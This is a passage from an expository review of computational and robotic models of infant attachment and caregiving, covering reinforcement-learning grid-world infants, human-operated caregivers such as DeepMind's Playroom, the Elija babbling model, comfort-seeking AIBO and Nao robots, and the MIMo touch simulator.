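The rule for recovering from distress explains the split. An infant beside the inconsistent caregiver can calm down in two ways. The caregiver may comfort it, with a probability of 0.1, or the caregiver may ignore it, with a probability of 0.9, and the infant may calm down anyway. The chance of recovery at each step is therefore

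0.1 + 0.9 × p

With the inconsistent caregiver, an infant with a self-regulation probability of 0.02 has a 0.118 chance of calming at each step, so its average wait is 1 ÷ 0.118, or about 8.5 steps, against 50 steps alone. An infant with a self-regulation probability of 0.2 has a 0.28 chance and waits 3.6 steps on average, against 5 alone. The caregiver therefore shortens distress by more than 40 steps for the first infant and by fewer than two for the second.

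The infant also has to reach the caregiver. If a hazard strikes in cell 5, that takes five steps, and the infant may calm down on the way. The averages below follow from the same rule and already account for this calming.

| What the distressed infant does | Steps of distress, self-regulation 0.02 | Steps of distress, self-regulation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays away from the caregiver | 50 | 5 |
| Walks to the inconsistent caregiver | 12.5 | 4.5 |
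| Walks to the comforting caregiver | 5.7 | 3.7 |

An infant with good self-regulation has a two-in-three chance of calming down before it reaches the caregiver. Even a perfect caregiver shortens its distress by little more than one step, when the penalty is still almost zero, and the infant then has to walk back to the high-reward cells. Staying away is much worse for the infant with poor self-regulation, because more than half of its upsets would last the 30 steps needed to reach the maximum penalty, compared with about one in 800 for the other infant.

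The caregiver can only affect an infant in cell 0, so its behaviour makes no difference to an infant that never needs to go there. Temperament can therefore hide the caregiver's effect, which also makes it difficult to infer the caregiver from the infant's behaviour. An observer who starts out thinking the three caregivers are equally likely learns almost nothing from seeing an infant spend its time around cells 7 and 8, because infants of all three caregivers end up there.

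A second overlap has a different cause. Some infants of comforting caregivers and some infants of inconsistent ones had an average position of around 3.5 in both moods. These infants did need their caregivers, but the best response to both kinds of caregiver is similar: go out when happy, come back when distressed and stay until the distress ends. Zhou and colleagues compared sample policies from the two groups and found that the preferred actions were much alike. An observer who could time the visits to cell 0 might tell the groups apart, since comfort takes one step with a comforting caregiver and 8.5 on average with an inconsistent one, but average positions blur that difference.

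If something similar happens in real families, it might explain part of the long argument over parenting and temperament. Parenting would appear to matter a great deal in a study of mostly irritable babies and hardly at all in a study of mostly placid ones, and both findings could be right for their samples. This is speculation, but Zhou and colleagues ran into the problem in a simulation where only two things varied, and families vary in many more ways.

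### An inconsistent caregiver that was too good

An earlier version of the model, described by Zhou, Doyle and colleagues (2024) in *Simulating Infant's Decision Tradeoffs Between Attachment and Exploration Using Reinforcement Learning Models*, did not produce an anxious style. In that version, the inconsistent caregiver comforted the infant half the time. The researchers recognised secure and avoidant behaviour in the simulated infants, but infants with the inconsistent caregiver behaved just like secure ones, and both groups collected a total reward of about 150 per episode.

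The reason may be that the caregiver's inconsistency barely lengthened the infants' waits, so they had little to adapt to. The infants in that version had a self-regulation probability of 0.04, so their chance of recovery beside the inconsistent caregiver was 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.04, or 0.52 per step. By the waiting-time formula, the average wait was 1.9 steps, less than one step longer than with a caregiver who never failed.

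Zhou and colleagues also considered whether temperament was the missing factor, whether anxious infants have a built-in reward that makes them seek out inconsistency, and whether the environment needed different rewards. Later that year, *Simulating Infants' Attachment* (Zhou, Doyle and colleagues, 2024) varied temperament as well as caregiving and reported patterns that "qualitatively correspond" to different attachment styles. By 2025 the inconsistent caregiver comforted the infant only 10% of the time. Hazards had also become much more common than in the earlier version, where they never exceeded 9% per step, and the penalty for distress now grew the longer it lasted, so the change in the caregiver may not be the only reason the anxious cluster appeared.

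### Other kinds of temperament

In their second experiment, Zhou and colleagues set each of the two weights in the infant's reward to 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, and self-regulation to 0.02 or 0.2. With three caregivers, this gave 54 combinations. Most infants with a higher β, which favours exploring over avoiding distress, moved farther from the caregiver in both moods.

A new cluster also appeared, made up of infants with an inconsistent caregiver, poor self-regulation and a strong aversion to distress. They always stayed at or near cell 0 because no exploration reward was worth the risk. These infants seem closer to real anxious-resistant infants than the cluster labelled anxious does. In Ainsworth's account, which the 2024 manuscript summarises, anxious-resistant babies explore the least and may cling to the parent.

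Raising α from 0.2 to 0.8, which shifts weight from the caregiver's treatment to the world, had no clear effect on where infants went. This is surprising because infants are rewarded for being comforted. When the two weights are equal, the step in which the caregiver comforts a briefly distressed infant is worth almost 0.5, twice as much as the best step of exploring, so in theory the infant has a reason to get upset. Raising α cut the reward for comfort to a quarter of its size with little effect, so that reward probably isn't what brings infants back.

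Zhou and colleagues also conclude that rewards from the environment may dominate and social rewards may play only a small part. Changing the infant's temperament in this experiment mostly didn't move it from one cluster to another. They point out that this goes against temperament theory, which would predict that an infant less interested in social reward would be more avoidant.

### Does closeness need a reward of its own?

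Bowlby thought that infants have an innate drive to stay near a protective adult. A simpler view is that closeness is a habit infants acquire because good things happen near the caregiver. *Does Infantile Attachment Require Intrinsic Reward?* (Zhou, Cross and colleagues, 2024) compared the two views in a one-dimensional grid world. One group of simulated infants received an intrinsic reward for staying close to the caregiver, while the other received rewards only from what the caregiver and the environment did.

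The second group developed infant-like attachment behaviour without any reward for closeness. Adding such a reward made some of the infants' overall behaviour more realistic but distorted the patterns within subgroups. Zhou and colleagues call these results preliminary and say more work is needed on how the two kinds of reward combine.

The comparison is also narrower than the title suggests. An infant that finds comfort rewarding already has a social drive, because its designer made another agent's behaviour rewarding. The experiment therefore tests whether a reward for being near the caregiver adds anything to a reward for being treated well by it. A cleaner test of the simple view would use an infant with no social reward at all, which returned to the caregiver only because its distress ended there. The weak effect of α suggests that such an infant might do quite well.

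### Infants that learn a safe distance

Zhou and colleagues' simulated caregiver never leaves, so the infant agents never go through the separation and reunion that psychologists use to classify real babies. Petters's *A New Direction for Attachment Modelling* describes an older simulation that includes both, in which an infant agent first spends a "home" stage with its carer and then goes through a simulated Strange Situation.

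This infant has four competing systems, for attachment, exploration, social need and physical need, and the most strongly activated one determines what it does next. The attachment system switches on when the carer is farther away than the safe range, a distance the infant learns from experience. The range grows if the carer has responded promptly and sensitively, and shrinks if the carer has been slow and insensitive. When it shrinks, the infant becomes anxious more often and takes longer to settle when the carer returns.

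The infant therefore carries the effects of its carer's treatment into a new room, as attachment theory requires. The process also reinforces itself. Petters reports that repeated interactions drove infants away from their starting point toward extremes of security or insecurity, and that some designs were sensitive to small initial differences. Two infants with the same carer script might then develop different styles, and neither parenting nor temperament would explain the difference.

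The safe range is a crude memory because it reduces every encounter the infant has had to one number. An infant whose carer was reliable at bedtime but unreliable in crowds would end up with an intermediate safe range. Petters was extending the model to store separate episodes with their context.

Chumbley and Steinhoff's *A computational perspective on social attachment* puts even more emphasis on learning. Their mathematical model assumes, for the sake of argument, that all children are born with the same desire for closeness and the same capacity to learn, so any difference in style must come from early relationships. The model shows that learning alone can produce different styles, but it can't be used to estimate how much temperament contributes, because it doesn't include temperament. It also omits exploration, which is why Zhou and colleagues built their own model.

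### Styles as dimensions

All of these models sort infants into types, or at least into secure and insecure. Gagliardi (2022), in *Human attachment as a multi-dimensional control system*, argues that this is a mistake. He treats avoidance and ambivalence (his word for the anxious-resistant pattern) as separate scales, each responding to a different failing in the caregiver. In his account, emotional insensitivity makes a child avoidant because asking for care seems pointless, while physical unavailability makes a child ambivalent because asking more insistently might work.

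His simulated child and mother are dots that move around a square room, with toys for the child in one corner and objects for the mother, such as a desk, in the opposite corner. The mother moves three times as fast as the child and sees three times as far. At each turn, each either approaches the other or explores, depending on how much need for care it feels and how far the present situation is from its target.

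In a highly avoidant pair (a level of 0.9), child and mother both aim for an emotional separation of 90 out of 100, so they keep apart. In a highly ambivalent pair, the child aims for 10 and the mother for 90, so the child chases its mother around her desk. As avoidance rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of turns that the child spent exploring rose from a little over 10% to almost 95%. As ambivalence rose, the share of turns in which the child felt a need for care rose from zero to almost 100%.

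These figures match what Gagliardi expected from the literature, which is unsurprising because the infant learns nothing in this simulation. He set the child's level in advance, gave the mother a matching one, and wrote targets that rise or fall with the level. He describes the evaluation as only qualitative and preliminary. The model does show, however, that avoidance and ambivalence need not be opposite ends of one scale.

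In the simulation, the pairs that looked secure were in the middle of the scales, at 0.5 for avoidance and 0.4 for ambivalence, although in theory security is the absence of both. Pairs with very little avoidance stayed close together and hardly explored. Gagliardi suggests that these pairs may correspond to rare problems such as compulsive dependence.

If attachment varies along continuous dimensions, searching for clusters is the wrong way to analyse Zhou and colleagues' infants. Each infant already has two continuous measurements, an average for each mood, and it may be more useful to ask how each average changes with the caregiver than to sort the infants into four categories.

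### Attachments, or positions that pay?

A sceptic could say that Zhou and colleagues' simulated infants just stand where the reward is highest, and that the researchers later gave those positions names from psychology.

An infant's behaviour can have a mechanical explanation and still be attachment. *Reinforcement learning models of tradeoffs between infant attachment and curiosity* hypothesises that attachment styles may be adaptive strategies for getting reward from both the caregiver and the surroundings. On this view, an avoidant baby has learned that approaching its parent is unrewarding. Bowlby also described attachment as a control system, something like a thermostat, that brings the child closer when the protective adult seems too hard to reach.

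The second half is only partly fair. Zhou and colleagues took their three caregivers from the attachment literature, where each was already linked to a style. But they reported that their 2024 inconsistent caregiver did not produce the expected style, so the model's results were not guaranteed to match the literature.

But the avoidant label has been applied to rather different behaviour. In the 2024 manuscript, the infant with the punishing caregiver stayed in cells 7 and 8, mostly in distress, and Zhou and colleagues matched this to avoidant attachment. In 2025, the label went to punished infants that explored very cautiously. Both kinds of infant kept away from the caregiver, but only the 2024 infant ventured far. In the standard description that Gagliardi quotes, real avoidant infants explore throughout the Strange Situation and don't cry when the parent leaves. Neither simulated pattern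 fits that well, since the 2024 infant was distressed most of the time and the 2025 infants explored so cautiously.

A deeper problem with the anxious label is that a real anxious-resistant infant stays upset even when the parent comes back and tries to soothe it. This cannot happen in Zhou and colleagues' simulation, where comfort always works at the next step. The simulated anxious infants wait longer because their caregiver is slow, and would presumably be as easy to console as the secure ones if they had a better caregiver. The two groups differ mostly in how their caregivers behave, so calling the infants anxious treats the caregiver's behaviour as a trait of the infant.

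Disorganised attachment doesn't appear. The 2024 manuscript cites a review of 20,000 Strange Situation tests in which about a quarter of infants were disorganised and 10% were anxious. Psychologists connect disorganised attachment with frightening caregivers, who are both the source of the infant's fear and the person it would normally run to. None of the three scripts mixes comfort with punishment. A script that did would be easy to write, though an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected reward might settle on one response to such a parent.

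Resemblance to the known styles is not strong evidence that a model has the right mechanism, either. Gagliardi reviews a 2009 model by Stevens and Zhang that produced avoidant, ambivalent and secure patterns by varying the child's sensitivity to calming and arousing stimuli. He also describes a 2017 model by Talevich that produced them by varying the caregiver's responses: increasingly rare for avoidance, constant for security and unpredictable for ambivalence. Models have now produced the same styles from the infant's body, the caregiver's habits and a combination of the two. Zhou and colleagues say they chose reward and hazard functions that would allow diverse behaviour. This is reasonable when building a model, but it makes finding several clusters less impressive.

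Choosing the test before building the infant makes it harder to stretch attachment labels to fit the results, and makes clear what would count as failure. Petters proposes using the Attachment Q-set, a list of 90 descriptions of everyday behaviour that psychologists use to assess children at home. One describes a child who, when held by its mother after a fright, stops crying and recovers quickly. Petters judged that his simulation could cover 20 of the 90 with manageable extensions and that 35 were well beyond it, including a child noticing that its mother is upset and trying to comfort her. The remaining 35 were filler items with no bearing on attachment. Progress is slow, and he had completed small simulations of only three items.

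Psychologists also have criteria for attachment that don't depend on styles. Khan and Blagrove (2026) collected them in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* to judge claims that people become attached to robots. Following Ainsworth, they require a lasting and emotionally significant tie to a particular figure, a wish to stay near that figure, and distress at separation. For the tie to count as attachment, the infant must also seek comfort from the figure when threatened and use the figure as a base for exploring.

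Zhou and colleagues' simulated infants reproduce comfort-seeking and exploration reasonably well. Infants with poor self-regulation and a comforting caregiver run back to the caregiver when upset and then set out again, while infants of the same temperament with a punishing caregiver hardly explore, much as attachment theory predicts. But the infants cannot show distress at separation, because their caregiver never leaves and only hazards and punishment upset them.

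These infants also cannot show a preference for a particular figure, which Khan and Blagrove say requires an alternative partner, because there is nobody else in the row of cells. A soothing blanket in cell 0 with the same effect on mood and reward would attract them exactly as strongly as the comforting caregiver does. Adding a second caregiver at the other end of the row would be a small change to the program, but it would not be enough to show a preference, since an infant that simply went wherever comfort was quicker would also appear to have a favourite. Khan and Blagrove note that in the first study to follow babies as they formed attachments, the person a baby chose was not reliably the one who did most of the routine care. A simulated infant that only adds up its rewards would need some further reason to choose someone who did less of that care.

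## What happens when a person plays the caregiver?

A person controlling the caregiver can respond to infant behavior that the programmer of a scripted caregiver did not foresee. But different people respond differently, and the same person may respond differently on another day.

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, ran the largest project in which people steered characters through a simulated home. The project had no infants in it and aimed to build agents that could follow spoken-style requests, but it still shows how to get human improvisation into a simulation. The researchers also argued against starting with live people, and anyone planning a human-operated caregiver has to address that argument.

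### Two players and a prompt

*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), by DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group, describes the Playroom, a simulated space of L-shaped rooms with toys, shelves and furniture that change from one episode to the next. Two people entered at a time, and each controlled a robot. They turned its gaze with the mouse, moved it with four keys, and picked up or dropped objects with a grab command. They talked by typing.

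One player, the setter, saw a prompt such as "Ask the other player to bring you one or more objects", looked around the room, and made up a specific request. The other player, the solver, then tried to carry it out. DeepMind wrote 24 basic prompts and up to ten modifiers, which added a condition such as referring to objects by colour. Each pair had up to two minutes.

DeepMind chose loose prompts as a compromise between free play and full scripts. Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2021), in *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning*, explain that people left to play freely drift into a few favourite activities and skip simple skills, such as naming objects, that an agent still has to learn. Full scripts would require the researchers to think of everything worth saying in advance. With a prompt, the researchers choose the kind of activity and the players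 supply the details.

One exchange shows what the players added. A setter who had to get the solver to lift something was looking at a red toy aeroplane, and asked the solver to lift the object next to the magenta table. The solver went to the table and lifted a blue keyboard beside it. The researchers counted this as a success, because the request was vague and the keyboard fitted it. A script that compared the lifted object with the intended one would have recorded a failure.

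DeepMind collected 610,608 Playroom episodes, which lasted 55 seconds on average. Setters spent about 26 seconds looking around and typing, and solvers took about 28 seconds to respond. The setters typed 320,144 different utterances using a vocabulary of only about 550 words. The researchers say the episodes add up to roughly two years of interaction, about as long as a child takes to become a fluent speaker. At 55 seconds each, the episodes total only about 9,300 hours, or almost 13 months, so the researchers presumably counted both players' time.

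The 2021 project moved to the Playhouse, which has several connected rooms. Episodes lasted five minutes and included about four requests each, and some setters could invent requests without a prompt. The dataset's 2.94 years of play are clock time, since 310,075 five-minute episodes add up to almost exactly that. By the same measure, the Playhouse dataset is nearly three times the size of the Playroom dataset.

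### A thousand failures for one success

DeepMind had people willing to play, but *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* argues that having them train an agent directly would waste almost all of their time. In direct training, a person would ask for something, watch the agent's attempt and mark it as a success or a failure, and the mark would serve as the agent's reward.

If an untrained agent succeeds by accident once in a thousand attempts, the person will, on average, give the same mark to about 1,000 attempts before seeing a success. At the Playroom's average episode length, that takes more than 15 hours. There is a 37% chance that none of the first 1,000 attempts succeeds.

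Another way to put the argument is in terms of information. A mark can tell the agent no more than the uncertainty it removes, which for a success probability p is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For an agent that succeeds half the time, H is 1 bit per mark. For one that succeeds once in a thousand attempts, H is about 0.011 bits, so almost 90 marks carry no more information than one mark given to the better agent. The researchers accept that a person could instead compare two failures and say which was less bad, but they still expect the agent to spend a long time making no visible progress.

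A result called the performance difference lemma explains why progress stalls. It gives the gap between the value V that an expert achieves and the value that the agent achieves:

V(expert) − V(agent) = Σₛ π*(s) Σₐ [π*(a | s) − π(a | s)] Q(s, a)

Here π*(s) is how often the expert is in situation s, π*(a | s) and π(a | s) are the probabilities that the expert and the agent choose action a there, and Q(s, a) is the reward the agent goes on to collect after that action. The sum covers the situations the expert gets into. An agent that never picks up a toy helicopter gets no practice putting one on a shelf, although it needs to improve its choices there.

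The lemma also implies that the gap shrinks to zero if the agent copies the expert's choices, because the difference in square brackets then shrinks to zero. DeepMind therefore trained its agents to imitate the recorded players first and left learning from live human judgement for later.

Imitation worked fairly well. Abramson and colleagues trained an agent called MIA on the Playhouse recordings to make the solvers' recorded actions more probable. People then played the setter with MIA live and judged it successful a little over 70% of the time, about three quarters of the rate for human solvers. The paper's abstract instead gives 75% as the success rate. The setters were not trying to make the agent fail. MIA couldn't handle unfamiliar words at first, but it learned to lift a drum and name its colour from less than 12 hours of recorded human play with a drum, and to clear a surface from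 about one hour.

The project also found some evidence that human judges are better than scripted ones. Abramson and colleagues wrote automatic tests of MIA's skills, and MIA scored low on naming colours partly because the tests didn't accept every reasonable answer, such as "cyan" for something blue. Correcting the counting test changed its scores by up to 30%. Similarly, a scripted caregiver ignores any bid for attention that its programmer didn't think of, whereas a person would probably notice it.

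None of this is evidence about how an infant develops, because the recorded solvers were adults who could already find their way around a room and read a request. MIA learned to copy them without any reward, so it had no social drives and no distress for a setter to relieve. If it brings a setter a toy, it does so because human solvers did. The setter's role overlaps with a parent's only in that both ask for things and watch what happens. The method could be adapted, for example by prompting one player to comfort a partner who is pretending to be frightened. The recordings can also be used to train agents to play the setter, as DeepMind did.

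The argument about the thousand failures applies to a person who waits for the agent to do something well. But parents respond to noises that aren't words and movements that aren't meant as gestures, so an infant can get useful feedback long before it can do anything competently.

### Eight adults and a babbling program

Adults did answer an infant model in this way in a simulation built to study speech. In *Learning to Pronounce First Words in Three Languages*, Howard and Messum (2014) used the model, called Elija, to test an idea about how children learn to pronounce. A child's "ba" differs acoustically from an adult's because the child's vocal tract is smaller. Most theories assume that children compare the two sounds and correct themselves, but Howard and Messum think the adult does the comparing.

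Elija first searches alone for movements of its simulated vocal tract that earn a high intrinsic reward. Ten numbers control the vocal tract, setting things like the position of the jaw and the height of the lips. The reward favours movements that produce noticeable sounds or sensations and that differ from those already found. It penalises effort and movements that must be very precise to produce their sound. Without the effort penalty, the search usually ended with the voice at full volume.

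Howard and Messum sped up this stage by steering the search toward vowels and particular kinds of consonant, then joining the results into syllables. After they removed clicks and other artefacts by hand, Elija had 927 sounds.

Eight caregivers then took part, four speaking English, two French and two German. Howard and Messum asked them to close their eyes and imagine that they were with an infant, without saying how old it was. When a caregiver pressed a key, Elija made one of its sounds and recorded for three seconds. The caregiver could reply or stay silent, whichever felt natural. If the caregiver replied, the program kept the sound and linked it to the recording of the reply. Otherwise, it deleted the sound.

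Howard and Messum report reply rates for six of the adults, two for each language. The rates ranged from 53% to 91% and averaged 78%, and every sound got a reply from at least one of the six. Excluding one English man, over 94% of replies were what the researchers call reformulations, in which the adult said the nearest syllable in his or her own language. The English man copied about 40% of the noises as he heard them. Howard and Messum suggest that he was imagining a younger baby than the others. In an older study of real mothers, 261 of 886 imitations were of non-speech sounds such as laughs and raspberries, so his behaviour was not far from a parent's.

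In the last stage, the six adults taught Elija words. The adult said a word with pauses between syllables. For each syllable, the program found the most similar reply that the same adult had given earlier, and played the sound linked to it. If the adult didn't like the result, Elija could try again, or the adult could repeat the word more clearly. Each adult worked from a list of about 220 to 240 words and succeeded with between 40 and 72 of them, 55 on average. But the adults judged success themselves, and after several minutes on a word, an adult may be inclined to accept a poor version of it. Phoneticians transcribed the adults' speech but not Elija's, because infant-like sounds are hard to transcribe reliably.

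The adults mainly supplied judgements about which of Elija's noises count as which syllables. Elija never compares its own voice with an adult's. To replace the adults, a programmer would need rules for matching strange noises to French or German syllables, and the adults didn't agree on those matches. German speakers often heard a "v" or "f" where English speakers heard a "w", a sound that German lacks. Howard and Messum found that for vowels, speakers of the same language agreed with each other more than with speakers of another language. For consonants, the English speakers agreed with the French about as much as with each other.

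Individual adults also had their own habits. One English speaker repeated the whole session four times, a week apart, and interpreted the sounds much the same way each time, while interpretations varied much more between English speakers. Every adult started with an identical copy of Elija, but by the end one copy had lost almost half of its sounds and another only 9%, purely because of who had looked after it.

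The thousand-failures problem didn't arise. With a 78% chance of a reply, each press of the key could carry up to 0.76 bits, about 67 times as much as a mark given to the Playroom's hypothetical beginner, though the information is about something much simpler than whether the agent fetched the right toy. Still, the comparison shows that a person can usefully raise a learner that can't do anything yet, provided the person responds to its attempts and not only its achievements.

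Elija's design inflated the caregivers' measured contingency. The program records only during the three seconds after it makes a sound, so it can't register speech at other times, and the measured contingency equals the reply rate. The adults also controlled when Elija babbled, by pressing a key. A parent can't control when an infant babbles and often has to respond while doing something else.

Elija uses a reply only to decide which sounds to keep. The program has no social drive. It detects a reply by checking whether the sound level rises above the background noise, so a cough or a slamming door at the right moment would presumably have saved a sound from deletion. The nine-month-olds whose mothers gave timely answers reshaped their babbling, whereas Elija only selects among sounds it already has.

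### Robots that bark for comfort

Unlike Elija, the learner in *Eliciting Caregiving Behavior in Dyadic Human-Robot Attachment-Like Interactions* (Hiolle, Cañamero and colleagues, 2012) needs comforting. It is a Sony AIBO, the same robot dog that Oudeyer and Kaplan had put on a play mat.

The robot has two small neural networks, one that memorises the patterns its sensors register and one that sorts them into categories. A variable that the researchers call arousal rises when the networks are struggling:

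arousal = (surprise + adjustment) / 2

Surprise is the difference between the pattern the robot senses and the pattern its memory recalls. Adjustment is how much the sorting network has to change to fit the new pattern. The program smooths arousal over time so that a single odd reading doesn't change the robot's behaviour. When arousal stays at 0.2 or below, the robot turns to find something new. Between 0.2 and 0.6, it stays still and learns. From 0.6 upward, it moves its head to look for a person's face. It also barks when arousal jumps to 0.8. Stroking the robot or showing it a face lowers arousal.

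To test whether comfort affected learning, an experimenter answered all the robot's calls for attention in ten runs of ten minutes. In another ten runs, the experimenter stroked the robot a few times at the start and then left it alone. Average surprise was 0.35 with the attentive experimenter and 0.65 with the absent one, so the robot learned the mat better when its calls were answered. The difference in adjustment was small (0.60 against 0.64).

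Hiolle and colleagues explain that the neglected robot spent much of its time searching for a caregiver, so it saw the objects on the mat less often and its networks didn't settle. Care did affect learning, but the designers had made distress stop the robot from exploring, and then supplied a person who could end the distress. A robot that kept exploring while distressed might have needed the person much less.

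The experimenter in those runs was also following a rule, either to answer every call or to answer none, and a program can do that just as well. The same laboratory soon switched to a program. Hiolle, Lewis and Cañamero (2014), in *Arousal regulation and affective adaptation to human responsiveness by a robot*, placed a small humanoid robot, a Nao, in front of a table of coloured objects. In their first two experiments, an automatic caregiver replied one second after each call by changing the variables that register a face and a touch. A person standing nearby took about as long, but a person's timing had varied with the robot's position, and the researchers wanted to compare two kinds of robot without that variation.

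### What the museum visitors did

Human caregivers are more informative when they can choose how often to respond. In the 2012 study, Hiolle and colleagues had 21 adults look after the AIBO at the London Science Museum, each spending three minutes with a "needy" version of the robot and three with an "independent" one. Comfort wore off quickly in the needy version. In the independent version, arousal rose more slowly and comfort lasted longer, so the robot seldom called for anyone.

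The adults enjoyed the needy robot more and found it easier to interact with. These differences were large and did not depend on the order in which people met the robots. The adults also said they were more willing to help the needy robot, though that difference was much less clear. Their briefing may have contributed to these results, because the researchers had introduced the AIBO as a baby learning with its caregiver's help. They had also explained what the barking meant and how to calm the robot, but not how the two versions differed.

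Most visitors watched for 10 to 20 seconds, patted the robot to see what would happen, and then showed it a toy and waited. The scripted caregivers in the earlier sections never try things out to learn what the infant is like. Hiolle and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment of theirs, adults timed their responses to a robot much as they would with a child, but only if they believed that the robot had child-like abilities.

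The visitors' preference for the needy robot is a problem for experiments on attachment. In Zhou and colleagues' row of cells, the caregiver treats every infant by the same rule, so the researchers can vary temperament and caregiving separately. A human caregiver takes better care of an infant that is rewarding to look after, so two infant agents with different temperaments would receive different care from the same person. The effects of temperament and caregiving would then be hard to separate, as they are in real families. An experiment on how infants and parents affect each other, however, needs the caregiver to respond to the infant in this way.

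Hiolle and colleagues describe a model by Ogino and colleagues in which a person plays parent to a virtual infant. The infant's pleasure depends partly on how much pleasure it detects in the person and whether the person behaves as it predicts. When the person stopped responding, the infant's positive emotion dropped, much as a real baby's does in the still-face procedure. Hiolle and colleagues point out that the model left out the caregiver's effect on exploration and learning, which was their own interest.

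### A robot that adapts to its person

For their third experiment in 2014, Hiolle and colleagues replaced the automatic caregiver with a person again, because they wanted the robot to adapt to someone whose attention varied. The robot keeps an estimate of the person's responsiveness, between 0 and 1, and updates it at each step while it is looking for a face:

estimate ← estimate + 0.03 × (1 − estimate) if it is receiving comfort

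estimate ← estimate − 0.03 × (1 − estimate) if it is not

The estimate starts at 0.5. Comfort wears off faster as the estimate rises, so a higher estimate makes the robot needier and a lower one makes it more independent. In the reported run, the experimenter answered every call for about 150 seconds, and the robot became needier. The experimenter then ignored the next two calls, and the robot shifted toward independence. By about 320 seconds, a single dose of comfort lasted visibly longer.

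The rule as published makes a very good reputation slow to lose. When the estimate is 0.95, each step without comfort lowers it by only 0.0015. It takes about 78 such steps to fall to 0.5, or about 23 seconds of searching at the robot's usual speed, but only about seven more seconds to fall from 0.5 to zero.

The rule also conflicts with the usual reading of attachment theory, in which an infant with a reliable caregiver should feel free to explore. In Petters's simulation, prompt care widens the distance at which the infant feels safe, but in Hiolle and colleagues' robot it leads to more calls and less exploring. The robot explores more when it is ignored, which resembles avoidant attachment, but the promptly answered robot is hard to recognise as a secure infant. The researchers wanted a robot that suits its user, and it's reasonable to guess that someone who answers every call doesn't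 mind being called. This makes the design sensible for a companion robot but a doubtful model of how babies become secure. The researchers also did only five runs, with an experimenter as the caregiver, so we don't know how the robot would adapt to ordinary people.

### Replaying an embrace

Recording a person's movements keeps some of the human detail while making the caregiver exactly repeatable. The clearest case so far is Vaculinova and Hoffmann's simulator, which replays an actor's movements around a simulated baby. The baby is MIMo, an infant body that other researchers built for studying early development. It has touch sensors and cameras for eyes.

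Vaculinova and Hoffmann made eight recordings of an actor who wore a motion-capture suit with 43 markers and held a newborn-sized doll with markers on its head. In two of them, she cradles the doll close and sways. In another she lifts it to her chest, and in another she holds it away from her so that they are face to face. In two more she holds it against her shoulder, and in the last two she holds it to her chest and strokes its back. The longest has 4,000 frames, and none lasts more than about 40 seconds. Together they probably run for less than four minutes, while the DeepMind datasets contain years of play.

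The simulated adult starts from average female body measurements, and the researchers resized it to match the actor. The recorded marker positions pull its body along the actor's path. The doll had only three markers, all on its head, so the recording constrains the simulated baby loosely. Its position also depends on gravity and on how the adult's arms push and support it. Vaculinova and Hoffmann chose this approach because they wanted realistic contact more than an exact copy of the doll's pose.

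The simulator's most useful output is a log of touch. The newborn version of MIMo has about 3,000 touch sensors, and the program labels each contact by whether it came from the caregiver, the baby's own body or the surroundings. It then adds up the touches in each of 50 body regions. The labels matter because people process a touch differently depending on whether they caused it themselves. The log also includes contacts that a video camera can't see. In the close hold, the caregiver's touch fell mainly on the baby's back and torso. In the stroking recording, it was concentrated on the back, where the actor's hand had moved.

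To check the log, the researchers covered the actor's upper body in skin-safe paint and had her hold the doll in three still poses. They then compared the paint marks on the doll with the simulated contacts. The simulation found most of the touched areas, but how accurately it located them varied.

It mostly missed the head. MIMo's head is a sphere, which doesn't rest in the crook of an arm as a real head does, and the markers on the doll's head had kept it from settling properly. This is a serious gap for anyone studying comfort, since supporting the head is a large part of holding a newborn. The paint test also didn't cover moving touch, because the actor was standing still. Both bodies are rigid and the hands are like mittens, so the simulator can't reproduce the softness of skin or the finer movements of a caress.

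Vaculinova and Hoffmann also compared the simulated baby's self-touch with manual counts from videos of real infants. Their hands touched their bodies at broadly similar rates. But the real infants were lying on their backs and exploring themselves, whereas the simulated baby's hands touched its body mostly because the caregiver was squeezing or rocking it. The researchers say that testing ideas about exploration would need a simulated baby that moves itself.

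Even if the baby had a policy and could learn, the caregiver would still score zero for contingency because her movements are prerecorded. They look like care because a person made them while caring for something, but nothing the baby does can make a stroke come sooner or last longer.

When a short recording is replayed to a learning infant, the caregiver can seem responsive by chance. If the baby fusses in 20 of 100 intervals and 10 of those contain a stroke, while 20 of the other 80 also do, the measured contingency is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, although the baby has no influence on the strokes. An infant that hears and feels the same 40 seconds many times could also learn when each stroke is due and fuss just before it. Starting each replay at a random point would reduce both problems.

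The other complication is that the physics is simulated live, even though the caregiver's movements are recorded. A baby that leaned into the hand would feel more pressure, and one that pulled away would feel less, but a cushion would provide the same kind of contingency. If the baby squirmed hard, it could slip out of the caregiver's arms, because they would keep following the recorded path instead of tightening.

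Better recordings would make the movements more lifelike but not responsive. Vaculinova and Hoffmann's actor was holding a doll, so she had nothing to respond to. The researchers say that the same method would work with recorded movements of a real caregiver and infant. The caregiver's pauses and soothing would then be responses to the recorded baby, not to the infant agent, which would be in the same position as the babies in the double-video procedure during the playback.

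## How can a caregiver be trained instead of written?

A replayed caregiver cannot react to the infant agent, but a caregiver trained to imitate the same recordings can. It estimates what a person would probably do next, even in situations that nobody recorded. The other way to train a caregiver is to write a reward function that depends on the infant's state, such as how calm it is, and let the caregiver learn by trial and error to earn the reward.

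Very few researchers seem to have tried training a caregiver for an infant agent. The parent in *Dynamic Representational Synchrony through Collective Predictive Coding* comes closest, because it learns to interpret its infant's signals, but its designers supplied the rest of its knowledge. Most of the evidence comes from agents that instruct or assist real or simulated adults, and how well it applies to infants varies.

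### Learning from recordings

DeepMind's Playroom recordings contain both sides of each exchange, so an agent can learn to play the setter, who makes requests, as well as the solver, who carries them out. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* trains a single neural network for both roles. The network acts as the setter when it receives a prompt and as the solver when it doesn't.

The basic method is behavioural cloning. The learning algorithm shows the network everything a human player saw and read up to some moment, then adjusts it to make the player's next action more probable. The quantity it minimises, averaged over recordings, is

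loss = − Σₜ ln π(aₜ | o₀, …, oₜ)

Here aₜ is what the person did at step t, and o₀ to oₜ are the observations so far. A step adds 0.69 to the loss if the network gave the person's action a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave it a probability of 0.01. The network never acts during this training.

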